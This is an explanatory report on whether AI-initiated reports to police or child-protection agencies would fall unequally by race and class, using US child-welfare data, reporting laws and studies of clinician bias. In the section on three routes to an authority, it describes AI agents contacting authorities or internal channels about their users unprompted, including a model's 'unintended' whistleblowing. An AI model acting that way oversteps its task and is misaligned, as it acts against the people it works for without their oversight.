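# Would AI-Initiated Reports to Authorities Fall Unequally Across Social Classes and Groups?

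## How reports to authorities arise, from human reporters and from AI

The police and child protection agencies depend heavily on other people to report suspected wrongdoing. In the United States, many professionals, including teachers and doctors, must by law report suspected child abuse, and they report poor and racial minority families at higher rates than other families. AI systems have begun to initiate reports too. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, scans conversations for signs of violent plans and sometimes notifies the police, as it described in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a company's files, can send reports themselves.

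A report to an outside authority about suspected wrongdoing or danger is AI-initiated if it starts with an AI system's flag or action, whether or not a person approves it. Reports by people often fall unequally across social classes and groups, and it is an open question whether AI-initiated reports would too.

### The duty on human reporters

A mandated reporter is a person, such as a teacher or doctor, whom the law requires to report suspected child abuse or neglect. Every US state has such a law, as the federal Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act (CAPTA) requires. According to the Children's Bureau's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023), 46 states name health workers as mandated reporters, 44 name school staff, 41 name social workers and 40 name police officers. About 17 states require everyone to report. Twelve states name commercial film processors and six name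 computer technicians. These workers are probably the closest human precedent for an AI company, because they also come across private material while providing a technical service.

The duty typically begins when a professional "suspects or has reason to believe" that someone has abused or neglected a child. Reporters must give the facts behind their suspicion, but they do not have to prove it. This standard is usually called "reasonable suspicion". It is a reporting threshold, the level of suspicion at which a reporter must report or chooses to.

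"Reasonable suspicion" has no set probability, and doctors interpret it very differently. *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,249 pediatricians in Pennsylvania with 1,581 in Germany, where the law does not require doctors to report. Asked what probability of abuse amounts to reasonable suspicion, a quarter of the Americans picked 50%, the most common answer, and nearly a third picked something lower. The same American doctors also said how high abuse would have to rank among their possible diagnoses. About half wanted it in the top three, and 23% would accept a rank below fifth. These answers are inconsistent, because a diagnosis with a probability above 50% has to rank first. The American answers date from 2005, and they show how doctors interpret the phrase, not how they act in real cases. Still, answers varied more within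 each country than between the two, which suggests that the wording of the law does little to fix the threshold.

The law encourages people to report suspected child abuse. CAPTA requires states to protect people who report in good faith from civil and criminal liability, and according to the Children's Bureau's *Immunity for Persons Who Report Child Abuse and Neglect*, the protection holds even if the allegation can't be fully substantiated. The Children's Bureau's *Penalties for Failure to Report and False Reporting of Child Abuse*, which covers the law as of February 2019, lists about 49 states that punish mandated reporters who knowingly or willfully fail to report. Where the reporting laws specify a penalty, it ranges from 30 days to five years in jail, from $300 to $10,000 in fines, or both. About 29 states punish false reports in their civil child protection laws, but only willful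 or intentional ones. A doctor with an honest but uncertain suspicion therefore takes less legal risk by reporting it than by staying quiet, which can bring a criminal charge. *How Should Clinicians Minimize Bias When Responding to Suspicions About Child Abuse?* (Letson and Crichton, 2023) notes that clinicians still hesitate to report because they fear losing a family's trust, testifying in court or facing a lawsuit despite the immunity.

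Staff at the child protection agency then screen the report to decide whether it describes something the agency should investigate. If it does, a caseworker talks to the family and gathers evidence. Substantiation is the agency's finding, after investigation, that evidence supports the reported abuse or neglect. The agency may close the case, offer services, agree a safety plan with the parents or seek the child's removal from the home. Letson and Crichton give an invented example in which a mother says she dropped her nine-month-old son when she slipped on ice. The fall accounts for the swelling on his head but not for the bruises on his torso. X-rays show healing rib fractures, the hospital reports the case, and the agency sets up a safety plan while it investigates.

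A report is false if the person reported did not do, and was not going to do, what the reporter suspected. An unsubstantiated report can still be true, because the agency may simply have found too little evidence.

### What the law asks of AI companies

US federal law imposes a narrow reporting duty on online providers. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a provider that obtains "actual knowledge" of apparent child sexual exploitation must report it to a national tipline. Van Dort (2026) points out in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that the statute does not require providers to search for such material, and that fines for the largest providers reach $850,000.

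Federal law permits providers to report threats of violence but does not require them to. The Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from giving customers' communications to the government, but it makes an exception when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it. As of March 2026, Van Dort found no US law that requires a provider to report a credible threat. Courts might still find a duty in negligence law. The usual precedent is the case of Tatiana Tarasoff, whom a psychiatric patient killed after telling his therapist that he meant to. California's supreme court held in 1976 that therapists owe a duty of care to the people their patients threaten. In VOX-Pol's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, the legal scholar Anat Lior considers it unresolved whether AI companies owe a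 similar duty.

Other jurisdictions have gone further or are considering it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to inform the authorities promptly when they encounter content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, would require chatbot services to adopt emergency measures for crises. Operators would also have to describe any protocols they have for alerting the police and disclose how often they use them, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the bill was still before a House of Commons committee in early December. The bill lacks the clear national threshold for reporting threats that the Government of British Columbia (2026) had asked for.

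A legal duty to report would change the threshold for reporting, and whether such a duty would be wise is disputed. Van Dort favors one, with a tipline and a panel of experts who decide what reaches the police. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the law professor Robert Diab opposes one. He writes that Canada already requires doctors, banks and internet providers to report certain things, but that an AI company would have to predict violence from fragments of conversation, without the psychiatric history, criminal record or information about access to weapons that a threat assessment normally uses. He adds that people also use chatbots to write crime novels and to vent. He predicts that a company under a legal duty would report ambiguous cases to protect itself, and argues that a panel of experts would be reading the same fragments. His prediction seems sound,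 since mandated reporters already face similar incentives. His point about the panel is weaker, because experts could still recognize many cases of fiction from the conversation alone.

### Three routes from an AI system to an authority

The route with the most public documentation is the provider referral, an AI company's report to the police or another authority about a user of its own service. At OpenAI, automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag a conversation or account. Trained staff then read it in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate it. Escalated cases get a deeper investigation against structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk to others, even if the user has not named a target, method or time. OpenAI does not refer most cases to the police. It told the Canadian government that it had not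 notified the police when, in June 2025, it banned a user who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in British Columbia.

With built-in reporting, the organization that deploys an AI system gives it a reporting channel and instructions for using it. The organization could be a school district that monitors pupils' accounts, a bank or an employer. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay about AI companies' own internal systems, describes an agent that is speeding up training code when it discovers that its user has given an outside account access to unreleased models and switched off the alerts. The agent reports this through the company's whistleblowing channel without telling the user. This internal report would become an AI-initiated report only if it went on to a regulator or the police, and the essay leaves open when it should. The essay also warns that AI systems could produce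 an enormous number of false positives because they have less context and are worse calibrated than employees. The law is also unsettled. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) asks whether European whistleblower protections extend to people who delegate reporting to software, and who is liable when the software wrongly accuses someone.

Unprompted reporting happens when an agent contacts an authority without being asked to or given a channel for doing so. The agent needs only evidence that looks like wrongdoing and a tool that reaches the outside world. Developers treat this as a fault. In documentation quoted in *AIs as Whistleblowers*, Anthropic calls whistleblowing by Claude Opus 4.7, one of its earlier models, "unintended behavior" and says it observed this only in scenarios where an organization was deliberately concealing serious harm. Anthropic advised customers against giving the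 model powerful tools in settings where it might read evidence of apparent wrongdoing.

The routes differ in who can be reported and in who can stop a mistaken report. Provider referrals concern a company's own users. Built-in reporting covers anyone the deploying organization monitors, including people who may never have chosen to use AI. An agent acting unprompted may report anyone who appears in the files it can access, and no one reviews the report before it reaches the authority.

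### From conduct to report

Whoever starts it, a report passes through the same stages. A person does something wrong, or doesn't. A report source, meaning the kind of person or system a report comes from, such as a school, a hospital, the police or an AI monitor, observes that person or fails to. The source flags what it has observed or lets it go, and in many systems somebody reviews the flag before it leaves the building. For a group g, this gives:

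Reports per head in group g = E × [w × s + (1 − w) × f] × h

- E is the share of the group that the source observes.
- w is the rate of wrongdoing, or of real danger, among those observed.
- s is the share of guilty people whom the source flags.
- f is the share of innocent people whom the source flags.
- h is the share of flags that human review passes on.

All five quantities can differ between groups. Inside the brackets, w × s is the number of correct flags per person observed, and (1 − w) × f is the number of mistaken ones. E is a crude proxy for surveillance exposure, or how much of a person's life is visible to people or systems that might report it. Referral-source bias is the distortion that arises because reporting sources see some groups more, which raises E, or judge them differently, which changes s, f or h.

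The same formula applies to human reporters. For a teacher who phones the agency directly, h is 1, as it is for an AI agent that emails the police unprompted. The Children's Bureau notes that in nine states, a staff member who suspects abuse first tells the head of the institution, who must then make the report, so a second person handles the case but has little discretion over it.

Because E and h multiply everything else, a source that watches one group twice as closely as another will report it twice as often, even if the two groups behave alike and the source judges them alike. When wrongdoing is rare, w is very small and (1 − w) is close to 1, so mistaken flags outnumber correct ones once f is somewhat larger than w. Few chatbot users are planning a killing, so a group's report rate would depend far more on how often the monitor flags its innocent members than on how reliably it detects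 the guilty. A legal duty to report that lowered the threshold would raise both s and f, so it could change who gets reported as well as how many.

The formula understates the benefit of review. It uses the same h for correct and mistaken flags, so review reduces the number of reports without changing the share that are correct. Competent reviewers would pass on a larger share of the correct flags than of the mistaken ones. With separate values, h₁ for correct flags and h₀ for mistaken ones, the formula becomes E × [w × s × h₁ + (1 − w) × f × h₀]. A single h is easier to work with, and companies publish too little data to estimate two.

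### Disparity and unwarranted disparity

A disparity is any difference between groups in reports per head. An unwarranted disparity is one between groups whose members are alike in actual conduct or risk. A disparity is therefore unwarranted if it comes from E, s, f or h, but not if it comes only from a difference in w.

Reporting rates can differ between groups even when nobody is prejudiced. Suppose two mothers treat their children the same way, but one lives in a shelter with caseworkers on site and the other in a private house. The mother in the shelter is more likely to be reported, even if the caseworkers are fair. Equal rates can also mislead. If one group has more abuse than another but the same number of reports per head, reporters are missing cases in that group.

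Nobody observes w directly, so researchers compare what happens to people who seem alike. *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine* cites Hymel and colleagues' study of children with head injuries in intensive care at 18 sites. Doctors were twice as likely to evaluate and report minority patients for abuse as White patients, and the gap was widest among children with a low estimated risk of abuse. That pattern points to f, the flagging of the innocent, although some children with a low estimated risk may still have been abused.

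Over-reporting and under-reporting both harm the groups they affect. Letson and Crichton describe over-reporting of poor and minority families and under-reporting of wealthier and White ones. Over-reporting leads to needless investigations and sometimes to the unwarranted removal of a child, which is itself traumatic. It also adds cases to overstretched agencies. A provider referral may bring armed officers to someone who has broken no law, and Van Dort warns that such visits can escalate. Under-reporting may benefit the parent who escapes scrutiny, but it harms the child. Letson and Crichton cite evidence that doctors missed abusive head injuries more often in White infants and in infants whose parents lived together.

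## Administrative records of who is reported for child abuse and neglect

Child protection has the largest body of data on legally required reporting, so it is the main comparison for AI-initiated reports. In the United States, the data come from the National Child Abuse and Neglect Data System (NCANDS), which collects records every year from all 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. Agencies investigate Black families far more often than White ones. Researchers disagree about how much of that gap comes from the people who report and how much from real differences in danger to children.

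### What the national data count and leave out

Agencies received an estimated 4,365,000 reports in the 2024 fiscal year, or 59.3 for every 1,000 children, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024 did abuse and neglect really decline* (2026), a blog post on the latest federal figures. Staff accepted 47.1% of them, which NCANDS calls "screening in". Most accepted reports lead to an investigation, but some lead to an "alternative response", in which a caseworker assesses what the family needs without deciding whether anyone mistreated the child. Agencies confirmed maltreatment of 532,228 children. Of the children who received an investigation or alternative response, agencies confirmed 15.8% as victims, while 56.2% had an unsubstantiated report.

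NCANDS holds no detailed records of the reports that agencies screen out, according to *Medical Professional Reports and Child Welfare System Infant Investigations* (Edwards, Roberts and colleagues, 2023). The national data therefore lack the child's race and the reporter's occupation for more than two million reports a year. New Jersey, New York, North Dakota and Pennsylvania could not supply complete counts for 2023 and 2024, so the federal government estimates them.

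The missing data matter because an investigation rate depends on the choices of both reporters and screeners, and some screeners use algorithms. The racial gap in investigations is smaller than the gap in reports if screeners reject more of the weak reports about Black families than about White ones, and larger if they accept reports about Black families more readily. We can't tell from national data which of these happens.

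Agencies have also become stricter in screening reports. They accepted 57.6% in 2017, and that rate had fallen by ten percentage points by 2024. The number of children who got a response fell from 47.8 per 1,000 in 2018 to 40.6 in 2024, and much of that fall probably reflects agency policy. Differences between states are also hard to interpret. Maine confirms 15.4 victims per 1,000 children and New Jersey 1.2, but according to Child Welfare Monitor, Maine is unlikely to have over ten times as much abuse. Pennsylvania handles less serious neglect through a separate system and excluded 176,496 such reports from NCANDS in 2024.

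### Differences by race

The Children's Bureau's annual report gives the race of confirmed victims but has no table of reports or investigations by race. According to *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025), agencies confirmed maltreatment in 2023 of 13.8 per 1,000 American Indian or Alaska Native children and 11.9 per 1,000 Black children, compared with 7.4 per 1,000 children overall. The federal table *FAM7.A Child maltreatment* gives 2022 rates of 12.1 for Black children and 6.6 for White children. Black children made up 22.7% of confirmed victims in 2024, according to CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026), though about 14% of American children are Black.

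Annual rates make investigations look rarer than they are, because each year's investigations reach many new families. Hyunil Kim and colleagues were the first to estimate how many children agencies investigate at some point before age 18. They used a synthetic cohort life table, which applies the rates of a few recent years to an imaginary group of children as they grow up. If q₀ is the share of children whom agencies first investigate before their first birthday, q₁ the share of the rest whom they first investigate at age one, and so on, then:

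Chance of an investigation by age 18 = 1 − (1 − q₀) × (1 − q₁) × … × (1 − q₁₇)

A constant risk of 2.5% a year would add up to about 37% over 18 years. Kim's team estimated the same share for all US children investigated by age 18, using data for 2003 to 2014, as reported in WashU's *1 in 3 children investigated for abuse/neglect by 18*. The estimate was 53% for Black children and 28% for White children, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *What is the cause of racial disparity in child welfare?* (2023).

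Later estimates are similar. *Contact with Child Protective Services is pervasive but unequally distributed by race* (Edwards, Wakefield and colleagues, 2021) covers the 20 most populous US counties from 2014 to 2018. In the median county, 34.5% of children experienced an investigation by age 18. The share of Black children ranged from about 33% in King County, Washington, to about 63% in Maricopa County, Arizona, and exceeded 50% in 11 of the 20 counties. The share of White children was between 15% and 35% in most counties. The newest national estimate, in *Cumulative Risks of Child Welfare System Involvement in the United States, 2016-2023*, is 32.2% for all children. The largest decline came between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic began.

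The method can overstate these risks. If an agency gives a child a new identification number, a second investigation is counted as a first. Edwards, Wakefield and colleagues expect less of this error in large counties, which probably keep better records. The error would have to be much more common in Black children's records to explain a gap as wide as the one they found.

Kim pointed out that 30% to 40% of people in national surveys say they were mistreated as children, which is close to the share of children agencies investigate. This is weak evidence that agencies investigate the right families, because the two shares could match even if many investigated children were safe and many mistreated children never came to an agency's attention.

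A large gap between groups can also come from unusually few reports about the better-off group. *Racial residential segregation and disparities* found that the counties with the widest Black–White gaps did not have above-average reporting rates for Black children, so White children in those counties must have had unusually low rates. Their families may have been safer, or reporters may have been missing cases.

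### Who makes the reports

Professionals made 70.9% of the reports that agencies accepted in 2023, according to the Children's Bureau. Police and other legal staff made 21.4%, school staff 21.1% and medical staff 11.2%. Friends, neighbors, relatives and other nonprofessionals made 14.8%. The rest came from anonymous, unknown or unclassified sources.

The federal tables do not break down report sources by race. Edwards, Roberts and colleagues used the underlying records to do this for infants whom agencies investigated after a medical professional's report. In 2010 there were 23.5 such investigations per 1,000 Black infants and 11.2 per 1,000 White infants. By 2019 the rates had risen to 54.2 and 24.6. The ratio barely changed, from 2.1 to 2.2, but the difference grew from about 12 infants per 1,000 to about 30. When reporting doubles, this difference can double too, even if the reporters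 are no more biased than before.

The growth came mainly from medical reports, while reports from teachers, police and others stayed fairly stable. Changes in the law may partly explain this. In 2000, 12 states required health workers to report substance use by people giving birth, and by 2020, 27 states and the District of Columbia did. In the 25 states with usable data for 2019, agencies investigated 44 per 1,000 Black infants for substance exposure after a medical report, compared with 29 for Native American infants, 20 for White infants and 11 for Hispanic infants.

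These gaps vary widely by state. In Minnesota, Native American infants were 13 times as likely as White infants to face such an investigation, and Black infants seven times as likely. Hispanic infants had higher rates than White infants in only five of the 25 states. Hospitals choose whom to test for drugs, so a hospital that tests one group more often will find more drug use in that group even if use is equal. Edwards, Roberts and colleagues cite some research that found more testing or reporting of Black infants and some that found no racial difference in reporting. Their own data cannot separate unequal testing from unequal drug use.

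### How class enters

The federal report has no table of rates by family income, so the evidence on class is less direct. Maltreatment is probably more common in poor families. More generous cash welfare programs have reduced child protection contact for both Black and White families, which suggests that lack of money is part of the cause. The reduction also suggests that any extra scrutiny by benefits offices does not cancel out the help from the money.

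Poverty can also look like neglect. Neglect accounted for 65.4% of maltreatment in 2024 and physical abuse for 15.7%, according to CWLA. Neglect usually means failing to provide adequate food, clothing, housing, medical care or supervision, and most of these cost money. A teacher who sees a hungry child in a thin coat may not know whether the parents are careless or poor. Some states have tried to separate poverty from neglect. Texas now defines neglect as "blatant disregard" for the consequences of a parent's conduct, together with actual harm or immediate danger. Other states have changed the training of mandated reporters or set up separate phone lines for families who need material help.

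Poor families may also come into contact with more people who report. Someone who can't afford a private doctor or a lawyer is more likely to deal with public hospitals, benefits offices and the police, whose staff all make reports. *Association between emergency department utilization and the risk of child maltreatment* found that, among children under four, those with two or three emergency visits were 72% more likely to be victims of identified maltreatment than those with one visit. For children with four or more visits, the increase was over 200%. It is hard to tell how much of this reflects greater danger to the children and how much reflects more contact with people who report.

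Frequent visits, which the study treats as a marker of risk, also give staff more chances to notice abuse, and this alone could produce the same pattern. If staff have the same small chance of noticing abuse at every visit, a child with two visits is about twice as likely to be noticed as a child with one, an increase of 100%. A child with four visits is about four times as likely. The study's increases are no bigger than this calculation predicts. Abused children may well visit hospitals more often because of their injuries, but the number of visits can't show how much of the increase comes from that.

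### The dispute over risk and bias

Brown, Cornelius and colleagues (2026), in *An exploratory study of addressing bias for child abuse teams*, describe two competing explanations of the racial gap. The first is that Black children face more of the conditions that lead to maltreatment, above all economic insecurity. The second is that personal and structural racism lead people to report and investigate Black families more than their conduct warrants. Brown and colleagues lean toward the second. They accept that poverty and maltreatment are related but do not think this explains the whole gap, and they argue that clinicians often rely on a "gut-feeling" about which families are risky.

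The fullest case for the first explanation is *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Child Protective Services Reporting, Substantiation and Placement*, by Drake, Jones and colleagues (2023). They compared racial gaps in reporting from 2005 to 2019 with gaps in child poverty, infant mortality and other measures that do not depend on child protection agencies. They found "no evidence that Black children were overreported relative to observed risks and harms". The Brown School at Drake's university summarized the result as "risk, not racism" in *Data Show Disparities in Referrals to Child Protective Services*.

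This side's most striking numbers are on child deaths. Reporters can overlook neglect for years, but officials learn of a child's death in almost any family.

| Measure | Black children | White children | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated by age 18 (2003–2014 data) | 53% | 28% | 1.9 | Child Welfare Monitor |
| Infants investigated after a medical report, 2019 | 5.4% | 2.5% | 2.2 | Edwards and colleagues |
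| Confirmed victims per 1,000, 2022 | 12.1 | 6.6 | 1.8 | *FAM7.A Child maltreatment* |
| Deaths from maltreatment per 100,000, 2023 | 6.04 | 1.94 | 3.1 | Children's Bureau |

The racial gap in deaths is much wider than the gaps in investigations and confirmed cases. If reporters were mainly reacting to race, we would expect the gap in deaths to be narrower than the other two.

The advocacy group NCCPR, which campaigns against what it calls "family policing", rejects the study. NCCPR's *Analysis of Drake et al.* (2023) says Drake and colleagues belong to a "caucus of denial" that thinks child welfare is immune from the racism in the rest of American life. Racism elsewhere is a good reason to look for bias in child protection, but it does not show how large that bias is.

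Other objections to the comparison with deaths are stronger. About 2,000 children die of maltreatment each year, while more than half a million are confirmed as victims, most of them of neglect. A threefold gap in the rarest and worst cases may not hold for ordinary neglect. Officials also decide which deaths count as maltreatment, and their methods change. Child Welfare Monitor attributes the entire recent fall in recorded deaths to five states that acknowledged changes or errors in their counting. Infant deaths are easier to count, but many have causes unrelated to how parents treat their children.

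A more basic problem is that report rates include mistaken reports, which need not rise in proportion to harm. Take two invented groups. In group A, 6% of parents mistreat their children, and in group B, 2% do, so true maltreatment differs by a factor of three. Reporters see both groups equally, report half of the guilty parents in each, and mistakenly report 3% of the innocent ones. The report rates are then:

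- Group A: 0.06 × 0.5 + 0.94 × 0.03 = 5.8%
- Group B: 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 3.9%

Fair reporting therefore gives a ratio of about 1.5, well below three. Now suppose that reporters become harsher toward group A and report 5% of its innocent parents. Group A's report rate rises to 7.7%, and the ratio rises to about 2. Because this is still below three, comparing reports with harm would reveal no over-reporting, even though innocent parents in group A are two thirds more likely to be reported than those in group B.

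This objection matters more if many reports are mistaken. Most investigated children are never confirmed as victims, but Kim argues that children face similar risks whether or not their cases are substantiated. If so, many unsubstantiated reports concern children in real danger, which makes the comparison with harm more convincing. But if most unsubstantiated reports concern safe children, the comparison could miss a good deal of bias.

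Investigation rates match death rates less closely for Hispanic children. Nationally, Hispanic children die of maltreatment slightly less often than White children (1.76 against 1.94 per 100,000), but in the 20 largest counties, agencies tended to investigate 25% to 40% of Hispanic children, a somewhat higher range than for White children. Death rates in big cities may differ from the national rates, and poverty may explain part of the difference in investigations. Still, anyone who cites death rates as evidence that Black children are not over-reported should accept that the same comparison suggests Hispanic children in these counties are over-reported.

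If poor parents mistreat their children more often, it makes sense to compare Black and White families with similar incomes. But adjusting for poverty also removes any part of the racial gap that arises because poor families deal with more people who report. A study could find no racial gap among equally poor families even if all poor families were reported too often. That finding would be good evidence against racial bias by reporters, but it would not rule out class bias.

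The two sides are closer on policy than their language suggests. The Brown School says the paper recommends reducing disparities in income and access to services, and giving families preventive help, including material assistance. Brown and colleagues also say that structural racism raises the real risk of maltreatment. The two sides still disagree about whether reporters treat similar families differently. Chart reviews of injured children and experiments with invented cases test this more directly than national totals.

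### Do repeat reports come from danger or surveillance?

Some researchers have tried to answer the surveillance argument by following the same children over time. *Lifetime rates and types of subsequent child protection system contact* (Palmer, Font and colleagues, 2023) studied 43,419 children born in California in 2000 whose first investigation concerned only neglect. The study excluded children whom the agency had removed from home and never returned. By age 18, 64% of the children had been reported again, 29% had a later substantiated allegation and 16% had later entered foster care.

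Palmer and colleagues asked whether overzealous surveillance or one person calling repeatedly might explain these repeat reports. For 67% of the children with a repeat report, the records included the source of both the first report and at least one later one. In 94% of these cases, a different kind of source had made a later report, such as a teacher after a doctor. Palmer and colleagues regard agreement across systems as a sign of real danger because reporters in one system cannot look up reports from another.

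The finding makes it unlikely that most repeat reports come from one hostile neighbor or one prejudiced teacher. Even if none of the children with missing records had a second kind of source, the share would still be 63%. But the finding is much weaker evidence against surveillance in general, because chance alone would produce a figure about as high.

Police made 20% of the first reports in the study, medical staff 16%, other professionals 16%, school or daycare staff 14%, and everyone else 34%. If everyone else counts as one kind of source and later reports came at random from the same mix, a repeat report would have a 77% chance of coming from a different kind of source than the first. Among children with any repeat reports, the median was three, which gives about a 98% chance that at least one came from a different kind of source. A figure of 94% is therefore unsurprising whether reporters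 were responding to danger or to poverty.

Different reporters can also make the same mistake. A nurse, a police officer and a teacher may each see a crowded apartment and suspect neglect without knowing about the others' reports. A family that deals with many public services also has more kinds of people who might report it, so heavy surveillance would itself produce reports from several sources. Reporters also sometimes know about earlier cases, for example when an investigator phones a school for information and thereby reveals the investigation.

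The events that followed the repeat reports are better evidence of danger. More than half of the children with a repeat report had a later allegation of physical or sexual abuse, which is harder to confuse with poverty than neglect is. Among infants who stayed at home after an unsubstantiated first report, 29% later entered foster care. Knowing a family's history may make agencies quicker to remove a child, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the removals. Many of these children were probably in danger.

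That conclusion leaves the racial gap unexplained. The study begins with families an agency had already investigated, so it cannot show whether equally dangerous families escaped a first report. Black and White children had similar numbers of different reporters, and Hispanic children had fewer. This is some evidence against heavier surveillance of Black families after the first investigation, but it would not reveal bias in who gets investigated in the first place.

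### Lower contact in South Australia

*Child protection contact among children of culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds* (Abdul Rahim, Pilkington and colleagues, 2023) directly measured contact with possible reporters in South Australia. It linked the birth, school and child protection records of 76,563 children, 12.1% of whom were from "culturally and linguistically diverse" backgrounds. This Australian term covers non-Indigenous children who speak a language other than English at home or have a parent born in a country where English is not the main language.

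The agency had accepted a report about 11.2% of the culturally diverse children and 18.8% of the others by the time they were seven. The gap widened at each later stage, and the other children were 3.5 times as likely to enter out-of-home care. The two groups had broadly similar rates of family joblessness and use of low-income school discounts. The comparison group included Indigenous children, whom Australian agencies report at high rates, but leaving them out did not change the overall result.

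A follow-up by Abdul Rahim, Pilkington and colleagues (2025), *Can Risk Factors and Opportunities to Be Observed*, used hospital, preschool and housing records to test whether reporters had fewer chances to see the culturally diverse children. About 82% of both groups attended a health check in the first weeks of life, and similar shares had been admitted to hospital. The culturally diverse children were more likely to have visited an emergency department (79.7% against 72.0%). By age seven, however, they were less likely to have a parent with a recorded alcohol or drug problem (3.1% against 8.9%), a parent with a recorded mental health problem (9.2% against 15.1%) or a recorded housing problem (17.8% against 25.6%). The study concludes that lower risk, rather than less observation, probably explains the lower contact.

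In 2023, the agency substantiated maltreatment for about 17% of the culturally diverse children with an accepted report and about 30% of the others. If reporters had demanded stronger evidence before reporting culturally diverse families, the rate for those children should have been higher than for the others. The lower rate fits the explanation that they were at lower risk, but does not prove it, because the agency also investigated a smaller share of these children, and language barriers may have made abuse harder to confirm.

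The measures of risk can miss problems that were never officially recorded, a weakness that also affects the American debate. The researchers counted a parent's drinking, drug use or mental illness mainly when a hospital had recorded it, and a housing problem when it appeared in public housing records. A parent who speaks little English may be less likely to disclose a problem or apply for housing, which would make the family look safer than it was. The measures of contact are also incomplete, because they leave out visits to family doctors and show whether a child had ever been to an emergency department but not how often.

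## Experiments and natural experiments on how people decide to report

National records can't show whether a doctor or teacher would have treated another family the same way, because families differ in many respects at once. *How does race influence judgments about parenting?* describes two methods that come closer to showing this. Researchers can compare professionals' real decisions about children in similar situations, or they can give people invented cases that differ only in the child's race. Both methods hold surveillance exposure fixed, since the reporter has already seen the child, and test whether reporters judge similar cases the same way. A third method, the natural experiment, uses events, rules or rotas that change who decides, or what the law requires, for reasons unrelated to the family.

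### Children with similar injuries

The best-known comparison of real decisions is *Racial Differences in the Evaluation of Pediatric Fractures for Physical Abuse* (Lane, Rubin and colleagues, 2002). It reviewed the charts of 388 children under three whom an urban children's hospital had admitted with a broken skull or long bone between 1994 and 2000. It excluded cases with an obvious explanation, such as a car crash or a confession. Doctors had reported 22.5% of the White children and 52.9% of the minority children. Experts judged that 12.5% of the White children and 27.6% of the minority children had abusive injuries.

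The doctors mistakenly reported minority children far more often than White children, even though the gap in reports (2.4 to 1) is barely wider than the gap in abuse (2.2 to 1). Comparing only these totals, as Drake and colleagues did with national data, would show little sign of over-reporting. But if the doctors reported every abusive injury, they must also have reported about 11% of the White children and about 35% of the minority children who had other injuries. The study's direct comparison supports this rough calculation, since among children at least 12 months old with accidental injuries, doctors were more than three times as likely to report minority children.

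Others who cite the study tend to leave out that age limit. *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine* says that minority children were eight times as likely to get a skeletal survey, a set of X-rays that looks for hidden fractures, and four times as likely to be reported, without mentioning age. Lane's own later account, in Lane and Seltzer's *How Should Clinicians and Health Care Organizations Promote Equity in Child Abuse* (2023), does give ages. It puts the ratio for skeletal surveys at nearly nine to one among children aged one to three, and the ratio for reports at just over three to one for accidental injuries in children of at least 12 months. The age matters because a baby who can't yet walk rarely breaks a leg by accident, so doctors have reason to suspect abuse whoever the parents are. A toddler's broken leg may well come from a fall, so the doctor's impression of the family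 has more room to affect the decision.

*Racial and Ethnic Disparities and Bias in the Evaluation and Reporting* (Hymel, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern among 500 young children in intensive care with head injuries. The adjusted odds of a report were 1.9 times as high for minority patients as for White patients, and 2.8 times as high among patients whose estimated probability of abuse was 25% or less. Reviews often describe such figures as "twice as likely", which overstates the difference. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If doctors report 40% of White patients, odds 1.9 times as high mean they report about 56% of minority patients, not the 76% that "1.9 times as likely" would mean.

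The gap also came from extreme differences at only two of the 18 hospitals. Hymel and colleagues found no local circumstances that explained these differences, and they attribute them to implicit bias among the doctors there. The hospitals contributed an average of just 28 patients each, far too few to reveal a moderate gap, so some of the other 16 may have had one. Comparing 18 hospitals can also easily turn up an outlier or two by chance. The study is decent evidence that some hospitals over-report minority families, but much weaker evidence that most do.

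Studies of testing are also mixed. In 2010, Wood, Hall and colleagues reported that doctors gave skeletal surveys to 67.8% of White infants with brain injuries and 84% of Black ones, according to *Reframing Child Protection in Emergency Medicine*. Among those tested, though, doctors diagnosed abuse in 61% of the White infants and 51% of the Black ones. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 41 diagnoses per 100 White infants and 43 per 100 Black infants, so doctors tested a much larger share of Black infants but diagnosed abuse in only a slightly larger share. They seem to have wanted stronger signs of abuse before testing a White infant.

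Abdoo, Puls and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and ethnic disparities in diagnostic imaging for child physical abuse*, did not find this gap at 49 children's hospitals between 2017 and 2019. Black and White infants with brain injuries had similar odds of getting a skeletal survey. Among children with broken arms or legs, the odds were 17% higher for Black children and 41% lower for Hispanic children than for White children. They found no consistent racial pattern once they also considered how often the tests found injuries. Hospitals may have improved since the older studies, but this study covered only testing, so it can't show whether doctors' reports have also become fairer.

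*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Child Abuse Identification and Inpatient Treatment* (Salimi-Jazi, Liang and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of hospital patients, provides more evidence about class. It used national records of 634,309 children admitted with injuries in five years between 2006 and 2019. About 2% had a code for suspected or confirmed abuse. Black children had 75% higher odds of such a code than White children, but only 10% higher odds after adjustment for age, insurance, local income, severity of injury and type of hospital. The same adjustment changed the odds for Hispanic children from 11% higher than for White children to 29% lower.

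The same records show a much wider gap by insurance than by race. Hospitals recorded suspected abuse for about 3.8% of injured children on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and about 0.7% of those with private insurance. The rates were 3.2% for Black children and 1.9% for White children. Infants made up most of the suspected cases, and differences in age may explain some of the insurance gap. Real differences in abuse probably explain more of it. But a doctor who knows a family is on Medicaid could also be quicker to suspect abuse, and adjusting for insurance hides any such bias.

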